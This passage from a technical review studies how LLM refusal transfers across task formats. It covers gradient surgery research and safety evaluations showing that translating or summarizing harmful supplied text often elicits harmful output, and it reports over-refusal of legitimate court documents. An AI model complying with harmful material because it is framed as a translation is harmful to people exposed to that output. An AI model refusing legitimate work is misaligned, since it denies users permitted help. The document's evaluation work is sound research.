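*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the weight on each task's loss so that gradient lengths become comparable and tasks that are learning more slowly get a larger share. It doesn't change the direction of any individual gradient, but balancing the lengths can be enough to lower both losses. In the example, this happens with weights of 5/3 on refusal and 1/3 on the task, which make the lengths equal and give a sum of (0.67, 1.33).

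**MGDA**, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. A small step against this sum lowers every task's loss unless the sum is zero, in which case no direction lowers every loss to first order. In the example, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125, and the update (0.5, 0.5) lowers both losses by 0.5η.

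*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, which searches within a fixed distance of the average gradient for the update that maximizes the smallest improvement across tasks. At distance zero, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and at very large distances it becomes MGDA. If the distance is less than the length of the average gradient, CAGrad converges to a point where the average loss is stationary, whereas MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any of many trade-offs between the tasks.

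*Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) sets a target for the cosine between each pair of tasks' gradients, based on a running average of their past cosines. When the current cosine falls below the target, the method adds a multiple of one gradient to the other to raise the cosine to the target, even if the two gradients don't conflict. PCGrad is the special case in which every target is zero.

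### A format missing from the training data

If the model also has a third parameter, which affects only refusal on harmful translation requests, the first two gradients become g_S = (1, 0, 0) and g_T = (−3, 4, 0). The gradient of the refusal loss on translations is g_C = (0, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to both. The training data contains harmless summaries and refusals to answer questions, but no refusals to translate.

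Before the optimizer acts, each of these methods produces some weighted sum of the gradients it has. Whatever the weights a and b,

a·g_S + b·g_T = (a − 3b, 4b, 0)

and its inner product with g_C is zero. To first order, refusal on translations neither improves nor gets worse, and no choice of projection can change that. If the developer adds refusals to harmful translation requests to the data, PCGrad's update becomes (0.64, 4.48, 2). Translation refusal now improves by 4η, and the other two tasks improve exactly as before.

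Real gradients are rarely exactly perpendicular, so it helps to vary g_C while still leaving translation refusals out of the data:

| Gradient of translation refusal | Change in its loss, plain sum | Change in its loss, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2), perpendicular to both | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 2), overlaps with refusal on questions | +η | −0.32η |
| (0, −1, 2), opposes the summarization task | +4η | +4.48η |

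In the second row, PCGrad improves refusal on translations without using any gradients from translation examples. Refusal on questions and on translations already shared a direction, and PCGrad stopped the summarization task from cancelling progress along it. Without that overlap, PCGrad would not have helped translations. In the third row, training on harmless data weakens refusal on translations, and PCGrad makes this slightly worse. It can't detect the conflict because it doesn't have the gradient for translation refusal.

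The third row could plausibly describe ordinary instruction tuning. A harmless translation example teaches the model to begin translating when it sees a translation request, but the developer wants it to refuse harmful ones. Refusal training on questions would counteract this only if refusing questions and refusing translations depended on the same parameters, such as those that recognise dangerous material or produce the words "I can't".

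In a model with a billion parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so the gradients of two tasks are unlikely to overlap much by chance. Springer and colleagues describe how this leads people to expect that harmless fine-tuning will leave safety intact. The same reasoning implies that refusal shouldn't spread from questions to translations unless the two tasks share something inside the model.

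Some methods try to create overlap. Riemer and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards pairs of examples for having aligned gradients, and they approximate it with a procedure that needs less computation. This could in principle link refusal on questions to refusal on translations, but it needs examples of both. The method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) has a similar requirement. It checks each update against stored examples from earlier tasks, so it protects a behaviour only if those examples represent it. If the stored examples were all refused questions, the check would not detect refusal on translations getting worse, unless the two happened to change together.

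Conflict and missing transfer therefore need different remedies. If refusal on translations falls when a harmless task is added to the training data, the developer can add translation refusals and use surgery to keep the harmless task from overriding them. If refusal on translations never rose while the model was learning to refuse questions, there is no conflict for surgery to remove, and the developer needs to add translation refusals to the data.

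## Experiments on transfer and gradient surgery in multi-task learning

Theory does not establish how much two tasks overlap inside a language model. Most experiments on this question test ordinary skills, such as answering questions about a passage or translating a sentence, and their results give a baseline for comparison with refusal.

### Training on one task before another

Around 2020, researchers usually tested transfer by fine-tuning a model on one task, fine-tuning it again on a target task, and comparing it with a copy fine-tuned only on the target task. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested 110 pairs of tasks this way on RoBERTa, an early pre-trained text model, with three runs per pair.

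Training on another task first improved results on the target task in only about 40% of the pairs. Without this first stage, the ten target tasks averaged 78.2 points. Starting with Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday events described in blogs, raised the average by 2.6 points, while starting with a grammatical tagging task lowered it by 9.9. SocialIQA is similar to Cosmos QA, with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, but starting with it worsened results on all ten targets, by 7.9 points on average. The amount of data in the first stage had no consistent effect.

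Some of the large drops in performance came from training runs that ended no better than guessing, which Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept in their averages. They suspect that the model also forgot some of what it had learned in pre-training. Target scores correlated with the model's ability to detect altered sentences, a skill close to what RoBERTa learned in pre-training, and the correlation came mostly from cases of negative transfer. If they are right, the first task hurt performance by eroding general abilities that the target task needed, and the two tasks need not have conflicted directly.

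Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, another early model, on one task and then on a target task, testing over 3,000 combinations of 33 tasks and data sizes. The best first task from the target's broad class improved the target score by a relative 5.4% on average when both tasks had all their data, and by 47.0% when the target had only 1,000 examples. Tasks from a different class often helped too. With 1,000 target examples, the best question-answering task improved classification by 44.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best classification task.

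These averages use only the best of ten or eleven candidates for each target, so they show how much a good choice can gain. Pruksachatkun and colleagues' averages are closer to what one could expect from an arbitrary choice. In both studies, the model was then trained on the target task, so the results measure how much the earlier training helped the later training. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions and is then given a harmful translation request has had no such second stage of training.

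### Task types the model has never seen

Instruction tuning provided a closer test. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on all but one cluster, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for other clusters. If two clusters were very similar, such as paraphrase detection and judging whether one sentence implies another, they left out both.

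The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt. It also beat GPT-3 on all six translation tests, although its tuning had included no translation. Its ability to translate must have come largely from pre-training, where about 10% of the text was not in English. Tuning on other tasks seems to have made the model better at using that ability when asked.

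A control experiment supports this reading. Wei and colleagues tuned one version of the model on inputs and outputs without instructions, and another with only the dataset's name before each input. Both did substantially worse on unseen task clusters than the version tuned on written instructions. Instruction tuning helped little when the task was to finish a sentence, as in pre-training. FLAN beat its untuned version on three of seven tasks that tested commonsense reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to.

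*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar experiment with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. After training on eight types of task, T0 was tested on four others, where it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets despite being about 16 times smaller. Its accuracy could depend heavily on the form of the prompt. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a passage, removing the instructions raised T0's median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%.

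Both projects found that more varied training data improved performance on held-out tasks. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, performance on three held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis. T0 improved on all five datasets in the comparison when the number of training datasets went from 39 to 49, and again at 55. Increasing the number of prompt wordings per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 also raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made the model less sensitive to wording on 7.

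In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, possibly because the training tasks used up the models' capacity. T0's developers, however, saw gains even at 3 billion parameters. They list a different architecture, a different pre-training method, and prompts more varied in length and style as possible reasons, but they didn't test which was responsible.

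### Choosing a mixture for current models

Most developers now fine-tune on a mixture of tasks and have to decide how much of each to include. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) notes that simple rules, such as equal shares or shares proportional to dataset size, are still common even though small changes in the mixture can change accuracy a lot. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats choosing the shares as an optimization problem and models how domains affect one another.

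In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) ran the most informative recent experiment for judging transfer. They used GPT-5-mini to turn one set of neuroscience papers into eight kinds of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, "multi-hop" questions that require combining several facts, and critiques of a study's methods. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, for a total of 751 runs. Each run in the main experiments used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen tasks, with none from the target task. Using the same papers for every task kept the subject matter similar, which earlier studies couldn't do because each task came from its own dataset.

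Transfer depended heavily on direction. On the largest Qwen3 model, replacing an average training task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first-order theory, in which a small step on either task changes the other's loss by the same amount, because Siboni and Rostami measured accuracy after whole training runs. The budget was also fixed, so adding one task removed examples of the others, and part of the measured harm may come from losing more useful data.

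Including one harmful task in the training mixture could cancel nearly all the benefit of the others. The largest model answered 20% of multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning and 22% after training on an equal mixture of the seven other tasks. When the researchers dropped critiques and two other tasks from the mixture, it answered 34% correctly. Critiques had made up only a seventh of the examples, so the loss of the useful data they replaced is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, models trained on mixtures chosen for one target task scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the remaining tasks than models trained on the equal mixture.

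Siboni and Rostami also show why the 2021 results don't justify adding every available task. A rise in accuracy with the number of tasks shows only that added tasks help on average. In the two neuroscience conditions, which tasks were present explained about 75% of the variation in a target's accuracy, while a linear fit on the number of tasks explained 11% for Qwen3 and almost none for Mistral. Choosing the training tasks whose text was most similar to the target's wasn't a safe alternative, because similarity didn't predict which tasks would do harm.

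The pattern of help and harm was similar in the two model families (correlation 0.88) but differed on a second set of papers, about cancer. The scoring is a weakness because an open answer counted as correct if a text-similarity program rated it close enough to GPT-5-mini's reference answer, and no human checked the results.

### Benchmark results for gradient surgery

If tasks interfere, altering their gradients might preserve the benefits of joint training. Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad, which removes the opposing parts of task gradients, on images and simulated robot arms:

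| Benchmark | Tasks | Result with PCGrad | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 groups of image classes | 77.5% accuracy, combined with a routing network | 74.7% for the routing network alone |
| CelebA | 40 attributes of faces | 8.69% error | 8.95% for Sener and Koltun's method |
| NYUv2 | Object outlines, depth and surface angles | Best on 8 of 9 measures, combined with a network design called MTAN | MTAN alone and one other network design, each with three weighting schemes |
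| Meta-World MT10 | 10 robot-arm skills | All 10 learned | Fewer than half for a standard shared controller |
| Meta-World MT50 | 50 robot-arm skills | About 70% learned | Fewer than half for a standard shared controller |

PCGrad's most impressive results were on robot tasks. Separate controllers for each skill eventually matched it, but they needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. Yu and colleagues also tested PCGrad with only its change to the gradient's direction or only its change to the length. Both versions did worse than the full method, and the length-only version did much worse.

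Some of PCGrad's gains on image tasks were small. One of its eight wins on NYUv2 was a depth error of 0.5904 against 0.5906, and the NYUv2 figures for the competing methods came from an earlier paper. The CelebA comparison was with another specialized method, so it doesn't show that PCGrad beats ordinary training.

### Does surgery beat a weighted sum?

A simple alternative is to multiply each task's loss by a fixed number and minimize the total. PCGrad is closer to this than it looks. In the worked example from the theory section, the refusal gradient was (1, 0), the task gradient was (−3, 4), and PCGrad's update was (0.64, 4.48). That update is exactly

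4 × (1, 0) + 1.12 × (−3, 4)

Giving refusal a weight of 4 and the other task a weight of 1.12 would produce the same step. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that every PCGrad step is equivalent to reweighting the tasks in this way, with weights that can change from step to step. The same is true of the one-sided projection in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, because subtracting the conflicting part of the other task's gradient is the same as adding a multiple of the safety gradient. So surgery has an advantage over fixed weights only if the best weights vary during training and the weights surgery produces follow them.

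Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several other specialized methods with the plain sum, in which every weight is 1. They used three image benchmarks, including CelebA, and the two Meta-World sets. They ran all the methods in the same code and tuned each method's regularization (measures against overfitting, such as penalizing large parameters) on CelebA and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. No method consistently beat the plain sum. When they stabilized ordinary training on Meta-World by storing more past experience and rescaling the rewards, the large advantage that Yu and colleagues had reported for PCGrad disappeared. PCGrad's average on MT50 was still slightly higher, but not significantly, and each run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. On CelebA, where PCGrad had to compute 40 separate gradients at each step, it was about 35 times slower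 than the plain sum.

Kurin and colleagues argue that surgery mainly reduces overfitting. When they removed all regularization on CelebA, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly drove each task's training loss towards its minimum, so conflict was hardly preventing the network from learning. The network then overfitted sooner than with the specialized methods, but stopping it early was enough to match them. Kurin and colleagues offer this as only a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may do worse in some settings.

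Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared the methods with weighted sums of the task losses, including on a language task. They trained small models to translate English into French and Chinese, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the training examples. Changing a task's share of the examples has the same average effect as changing its weight. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine shares and six learning rates, and plotted the lowest achievable French loss at each level of Chinese loss.

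PCGrad and the other specialized methods matched that curve but never beat it. The weights they implied barely changed in most runs, which explains why fixed weights could reproduce the results. The researchers had deliberately used a small model, with about 120 million parameters, to make the languages compete harder and give gradient surgery a better chance. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had only 610,320 examples, a roughly 30/70 split between the two languages beat every specialized method on both. This counts against the regularization theory, because Romanian was the task most exposed to overfitting and the specialized methods did worse on it than the 30/70 split.

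The two critiques also differ on how much the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues argue that equal weights are enough with proper regularization. Xin and colleagues found that weights mattered a great deal on Cityscapes, where one task's loss was about ten times the other's and most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Xin and colleagues' result seems the safer guide for balancing refusal against a much larger body of ordinary data.

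Xin and colleagues also doubt many of the published gains. PCGrad's error on CelebA ranges from 8.69% to 10.01% across papers, a spread five times as wide as the 0.26-point advantage that Yu and colleagues reported. In Xin and colleagues' tests, PCGrad had an error of 9.35% and the weighted sum 9.23%. Trying only three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as repeating a run with a new random seed, so researchers who tune their own method more carefully than the baseline can easily report a false improvement. The ranking of methods also depended on how much each language counted toward the score. Among MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm, MGDA did best when French counted for 90%, but the other two did better when both languages counted equally.

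Finding good weights does take many runs. Computing separate gradients cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5, so trying six learning rates with surgery would take about as long as 14 ordinary runs, far fewer than 54. But a developer with a safety target needs to control where on the curve the model ends up, and surgery doesn't allow that. Xin and colleagues also found that the extra computation was better used on a larger model, since an ordinary model with four times as many layers trained at a similar speed and did better on both languages.

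*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) reports image experiments in which the best weights were rarely equal. The ranking of different weights was often similar for small and large networks of the same design, so a developer could search for good weights on a small network, using less compute. The amount of gradient conflict hardly changed with the weights or the size of the model, even though performance did, which suggests that conflict is a poor measure of how much joint training hurts performance. *AutoScale* (2025) compares 19 sets of weights on conflict, gradient length and several other properties to look for better measures.

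### Surgery on large language models

Gradient surgery stores a full gradient for each task, which takes a lot of memory at the scale of current models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out that with T tasks and N trainable parameters, it must store T × N numbers instead of N. The paper treats different wordings of one instruction as separate tasks and predicts that averaging their gradients will cause interference. LoRA reduces the memory needed because N then counts only the adapter's parameters.

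Other recent methods work on one piece of the model at a time. Large-scale training already divides the gradient into small blocks, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) resolves conflicts between languages within each block, so it never needs to store a complete gradient for any language. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad separately to each module during reinforcement learning on several domains. Because conflict varied a lot between modules, the paper argues that one projection for the whole model can be too conservative.

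The 2022 critiques don't settle whether gradient surgery works when applied to separate modules. Doing so amounts to weighting the tasks differently in each module, which no single weighted sum of the losses can reproduce. Xin and colleagues also did not study reinforcement learning, and Kurin and colleagues used robot arms in their reinforcement learning experiments.

A convincing test of gradient surgery would have to include well-chosen fixed task weights, as two 2026 studies of models that both interpret and generate images do. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* compares PCGrad with equal weights and with a fixed 93/7 split taken from the weights an adaptive method settled on. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* compares surgery with weights based on the number of words or image pieces in each task, and adds a control that gradually shrinks the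 conflict between the gradients.

### What this predicts for refusal

If refusal behaved like an ordinary skill, training a model to refuse questions would improve refusal in some formats but might have no effect, or even do harm, in others. The similarity between two formats would only weakly predict whether training on one helps the other. Training on refusals in several formats and many wordings should usually help with formats left out of the training data, though a developer would have to test each one. Good transfer from questions to translations wouldn't imply good transfer from translations to questions. To balance refusal against other tasks, it would make sense to try different shares of refusal examples before spending extra computation on gradient surgery.

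However, refusal may not behave like a skill. French and Chinese competed for capacity in a deliberately small translation model, but a large model probably has room to learn both to refuse harmful translations and to perform harmless ones. These goals are compatible, and the model has to learn which texts to translate and which to refuse.

In one respect, refusal could spread more easily than a skill. Translating and summarizing require different outputs, but "I can't help with that" is a possible answer to any request. A model might therefore refuse in a new format without learning anything about that format. The danger is over-refusal, which has no real counterpart in studies of ordinary accuracy.

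The main reason to doubt that refusal will transfer is that refusing means not doing the task, while nearly all the positive transfer in these experiments consists of doing the task better. FLAN became good at following translation requests without any translation examples, and a request to translate something harmful is still a translation request. T0's training did little to teach refusal, because its developers left potentially harmful material out of their prompt collection. As discussed in the theory section, harmless translation examples could weaken refusal on translations. FLAN's results suggest that instruction tuning on other tasks could weaken it too.

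## Tests of released models on summarization, translation and extraction

Two large paired tests of released models had opposite results for translation. In 2024, Fu and colleagues found that two Llama 2 models refused harmful documents most often when the prompt asked for a translation. In 2026, Chu and colleagues tested nine models on nine tasks and found that translation led to harmful output more often than any other task.

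### Eight formats, counted by refusals

Fu and colleagues used 6,985 English documents on harmful subjects, ranging from fake customer reviews to bombs. They combined each one with eight prompts, mostly adapted from the templates behind FLAN, the instruction-tuned model described in the previous section. A document counts as processed if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. These are the results for the two chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

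| Format | What the prompt asks for | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Three sentences | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| Sentiment | The sentiment of the article | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| Case conversion | Capital letters restored in a lower-case copy | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Document question | An answer based on the article | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Topic | Business, science, world news, sport or none | 12.7% | 16.6% |
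| No instruction | Nothing (the document alone) | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| Next sentence | A continuation of the article | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| Translation | A Chinese version | 7.7% | 10.5% |

The 7B model refused 88% of the documents even when the prompt contained no instruction, so most of its refusals were probably reactions to the document itself. Compared with this no-instruction baseline, asking for a summary raised the processing rate by 14 points, and asking for a translation lowered it by 4. On the 13B model, asking for a translation or asking a question about the document made almost no difference. The baseline is rough because a model can respond to a bare document in many ways that avoid the listed phrases, such as commenting on it.

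The ranking of tasks was similar across different sets of documents. Besides the full set, Fu and colleagues tested three subsets of a thousand documents each (the most harmful, the least harmful and the most varied) and a thousand long answers from BeaverTails, an existing dataset of harmful questions and answers. Across the ten combinations of document set and model, summarization had the highest processing rate in nine, and translation had the lowest in nine. The exceptions were the 7B model on BeaverTails, which labelled sentiment slightly more often than it summarized (34.9% against 34.4%), and the 13B model on the least harmful documents, which translated 22.3% but answered questions about only 20.4%. Four of the five sets come from the same collection, so the ten comparisons are not independent.

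The larger model was not more cautious. It processed more documents than the smaller one in six of the eight formats.

A gap between formats can only appear in a model that sometimes refuses. Fu and colleagues left out three open models, Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B, because these models carried out the tasks on harmful documents almost 100% of the time. The result is therefore about Llama 2 and may not hold for other models.

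Google's Gemini-pro adds little support. The wide gap in its original results nearly disappeared when each document had its own chat. The model then summarized 42 of 100 documents and translated 39. The standard error of that 3-point gap ranges from 1.7 points, if all the translated documents were also summarized, to 9 points, if none were. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini-pro treated summarization and translation differently.

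Errors in the phrase list probably make Llama 2's gap look smaller than it is. The list misses refusals in Chinese, which makes translation look more compliant, and it counts refusal phrases that a summary or case conversion copies from the source, which makes those formats look less compliant. Translation was still the least compliant format. The entry "Hello!" could have the opposite effect, because it counts a greeting as a refusal and Llama 2 may greet users more often in some formats than in others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for which researchers had models edit people's text, reports that a model judge detected refusals better than keyword matching did.

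### Nine tasks, counted by flagged output

Chu and colleagues used 1,357 passages in ten categories of harm, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence, with an average length of about 311 tokens (words or word fragments). Their measure, the harmful response rate, is the share of passages for which OpenAI's Moderation API flagged the model's answer. They also scored how closely the flagged answers stuck to the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The averages across nine models were:

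| Task | What the prompt asks for | Harmful response rate | Closeness to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A version in traditional Chinese | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarization | A detailed summary in bullet points | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explanation | An explanation with examples | 0.352 | 4.94 |
| Story writing | A story based on the text | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polishing | A polished version | 0.319 | 4.94 |
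| Extension | Additions to the text | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Dissemination | Ways to spread the content to the public | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Style writing | Posts about an invented ethnic group, in the text's tone and style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Topic writing | Posts about the same group, on the text's topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

The tasks that depend most on the user's text have some of the highest rates, and the two that depend least on it have the lowest. Chu and colleagues conclude that reliance on supplied text makes harmful output more likely. But part of the pattern arises because they kept only passages that the Moderation API had already flagged, and a close copy of one should usually be flagged again. Posts about an invented ethnic group can also be harmless even if the model never refuses to write them.

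In a follow-up experiment, Chu and colleagues kept the task the same but varied the source of the material. They asked six models to write posts about a fictional character, based on 94 hateful passages, and had people label the results. The models could use only the supplied text in one condition and could add their own knowledge in the other. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate was 31.9 points higher with the supplied text alone. The difference was 23.4 points for Vicuna, 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 for Gemma, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote no harmful posts in either condition. Chu and colleagues take this to mean that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from a user. A simpler explanation is that a model limited to a hateful passage has little else to write about. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right because it counted harmful posts, not refusals.

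The kind of harm mattered about as much as the task. A hateful passage led to flagged answers in an average of 0.9 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.8 for a graphically violent passage.

### Newer models were not always safer

The nine models differed by a factor of ten:

| Model | Average harmful response rate | Flagged answers per passage, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.448 | 4.035 |
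| Qwen3 | 0.438 | 3.942 |
| Vicuna | 0.432 | 3.868 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.389 | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 0.118 | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 | 0.087 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.043 | 0.178 |

The middle column should equal the last column divided by nine. It does for GPT-5.2, but for Llama 3, 0.178 divided by nine is 0.020, less than half the reported rate of 0.043. Llama 3 has the lowest rate on either figure, but this doesn't show that it is the best model, because Chu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

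GPT-5.2, though much newer than GPT-4 Turbo, had a 64% higher rate of flagged answers. Violent and graphically violent passages made up 15% of the dataset but accounted for about half of the increase. For an ordinary violent passage, GPT-5.2 produced flagged answers in an average of 7.3 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than the older model on sexual content and on two of the three self-harm categories. On the third, instructions for self-harm, it averaged 2.9 tasks with flagged answers, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4 Turbo.

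Some of this increase may be deliberate. The Moderation API's violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury, and OpenAI's Model Spec permits much of this content in a suitable context. OpenAI also makes an exception for supplied text, so a flagged translation doesn't necessarily break its rules. But the rate also rose on tasks that the exception doesn't cover. For extending a passage, it was 0.120 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.354 for GPT-5.2. For advice on spreading the content, it was 0.051 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.179 for GPT-5.2. These increases are harder to explain as compliance with the Spec, though the API can't distinguish new harmful advice from a quotation of the original.

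Gemini 3 Pro is weak at a different task, writing posts in the style of a harmful passage. Its rate for this task was 0.414, higher than its 0.399 for explaining the passage. Its flagged posts scored only 1.8 for closeness to the text, which means that Gemini supplied most of the content. Writing new hateful posts about an ethnic group is much harder to defend than translating hateful text. Every other model with a reported figure for this task had a far lower rate than Gemini, except Vicuna, at 0.240.

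Some new versions of a model produced less harmful output than the version before, and others produced more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average fell from 0.448 to 0.402 with one update and rose to 0.435 with the next. GPT-4 Turbo's average rose from 0.201 in the preview version to 0.217. Meta's fell from 0.087 for Llama 2 to 0.043 for Llama 3. Chu and colleagues suggest that making a model safer may make it less capable, because the three GPT-3.5 versions had the same order on a public leaderboard as on harmful output. Three versions of one model are too few to support that.

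### Why the studies disagree about translation

The most important difference between the studies is what they count. Fu and colleagues measured P, the share of harmful documents in a given format that a model processes. Chu and colleagues measured the harmful response rate, which also depends on F, the share of the resulting answers that a classifier flags. If the classifier never flags a refusal, the harmful response rate is P × F.

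F varies between formats for reasons unrelated to refusal. A translation keeps every detail of the source, a summary drops some, and a one-word sentiment label keeps none. Translation therefore tends to rank higher when tasks are ranked by flagged output. Qwen3, for example, had a rate of 0.956 for translation and 0.740 for summarization. The first rate means it refused almost no translations. If it refused equally few summaries, which seems likely but isn't known, the rates differ because the API flagged a smaller share of the summaries.

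Fu and colleagues' own results also depend on the measure. They scored Llama 2 7B's answers with a classifier that rates how harmful an answer is. Summarization, translation and case conversion had the highest scores, even though the model had refused translation most often. Sentiment analysis had low scores. They found no strong link between how harmful a task's output was and how often the model refused the task. *Is Content Moderation for LLMs Task-biased?*, a student thesis, rewrote three safety benchmarks as summarization tasks and found that tests on them then detected more harmful content.

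When a model treats the two formats almost equally, the measure alone can explain a reversal in their order. In Gemini-pro's separate chats, translation would rank first by flagged output if the classifier flagged summaries less than 93% as often as translations, and it quite likely did.

A difference in how often the classifier flags summaries and translations can't explain a reversal in Llama 2. The 7B model processed 26.0% of summaries and 7.7% of translations, so the order would change only if the classifier flagged summaries less than 30% as often as translations. Judging by Qwen3's figures, the ratio is closer to 77%, assuming Qwen3 refused few requests of either kind. If the classifier flagged every translation and 77% of summaries, Llama 2 would score 7.7% on translation and about 20% on summarization.

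So the choice of models must also matter. Qwen3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro had translation rates of 0.956, 0.796 and 0.614, and together they account for just over half of the nine-model total for that task. Models like these seldom refuse, so the ranking of tasks for them depends largely on how much of the source each task preserves. Llama 2 refuses most of the time, so its ranking depends on which requests it refuses. This combination of measure and models is the most likely explanation for the disagreement, but this is an inference. Both studies tested Llama 2 7B, so scoring one set of its answers by both methods would be an easy way to check.

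Chu and colleagues asked for a detailed summary in bullet points, while Fu and colleagues asked for three sentences. A detailed summary repeats more of the source and is more likely to trigger a classifier, which probably narrowed translation's lead over summarization in Chu and colleagues' study.

The Moderation API may also miss harmful translations. In a follow-up on the 94 hateful passages, human annotators judged essentially all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Chinese translations harmful. In the main experiment, the API flagged only 1.3 of the same model's answers per hateful passage across all nine tasks. If it had flagged essentially all the translations, the other eight tasks together would have contributed only about 0.3, which is surprisingly little for a model with high rates on summarizing and explaining. If the API does worse in Chinese than in English, the true average for translation is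 above 0.512.

Document length is a weaker explanation. Fu and colleagues report an average document length of 1,520 but don't give a unit. The documents they print have roughly that many characters, and if the figure is in characters, their documents are about as long as Chu and colleagues' passages. If it is in tokens, they are about five times as long.

Both studies found that length can affect refusal. Among harmful BeaverTails answers, Llama 2 processed the longest ones most often in every format except case conversion and next-sentence prediction. Long and short answers may also differ in subject, so length may not be the cause. Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating a passage instead of replacing it with a longer one. Repetition had little effect on four models, but it raised the harmful response rate for translation by up to 21.1 points for Llama 3 and 7.8 for Llama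 2 when the text was close to their maximum input length. Length could explain the disagreement only if it affected translation and summarization differently, which neither study shows.

Four of the six models tested were more likely to translate harmful material when it made up a tenth of a text than when it made up all of a text of the same length. For GPT-4 Turbo the difference was 32 points. Real documents usually mix harmful and harmless material, so tests on wholly harmful passages may overstate how often a model would refuse a longer report or article that contains such a passage.

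### The effect of the output language

In both studies, the models translated English into Chinese, so the target language is unlikely to explain why the results differ. But it complicates each study's comparison of translation with summarization, because the two tasks also differ in the language the model has to write.

A test with several output languages can separate the two. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and prepared each in German, French, Italian and English. They then asked five open models to translate or summarize the passages into these languages. Summaries could be in a different language from the source, so the averages for both tasks cover the four output languages equally.

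The passages are legitimate court documents, though most describe sexual offences in distressing detail. The test therefore measures over-refusal, at least for a court. Three model judges labelled the answers and agreed almost perfectly on refusals (kappa about 0.98). They also recorded disclaimers, meaning warnings about the content attached to a finished answer:

| Model | Refused summaries | Refused translations | Summaries with a disclaimer | Translations with a disclaimer |
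|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

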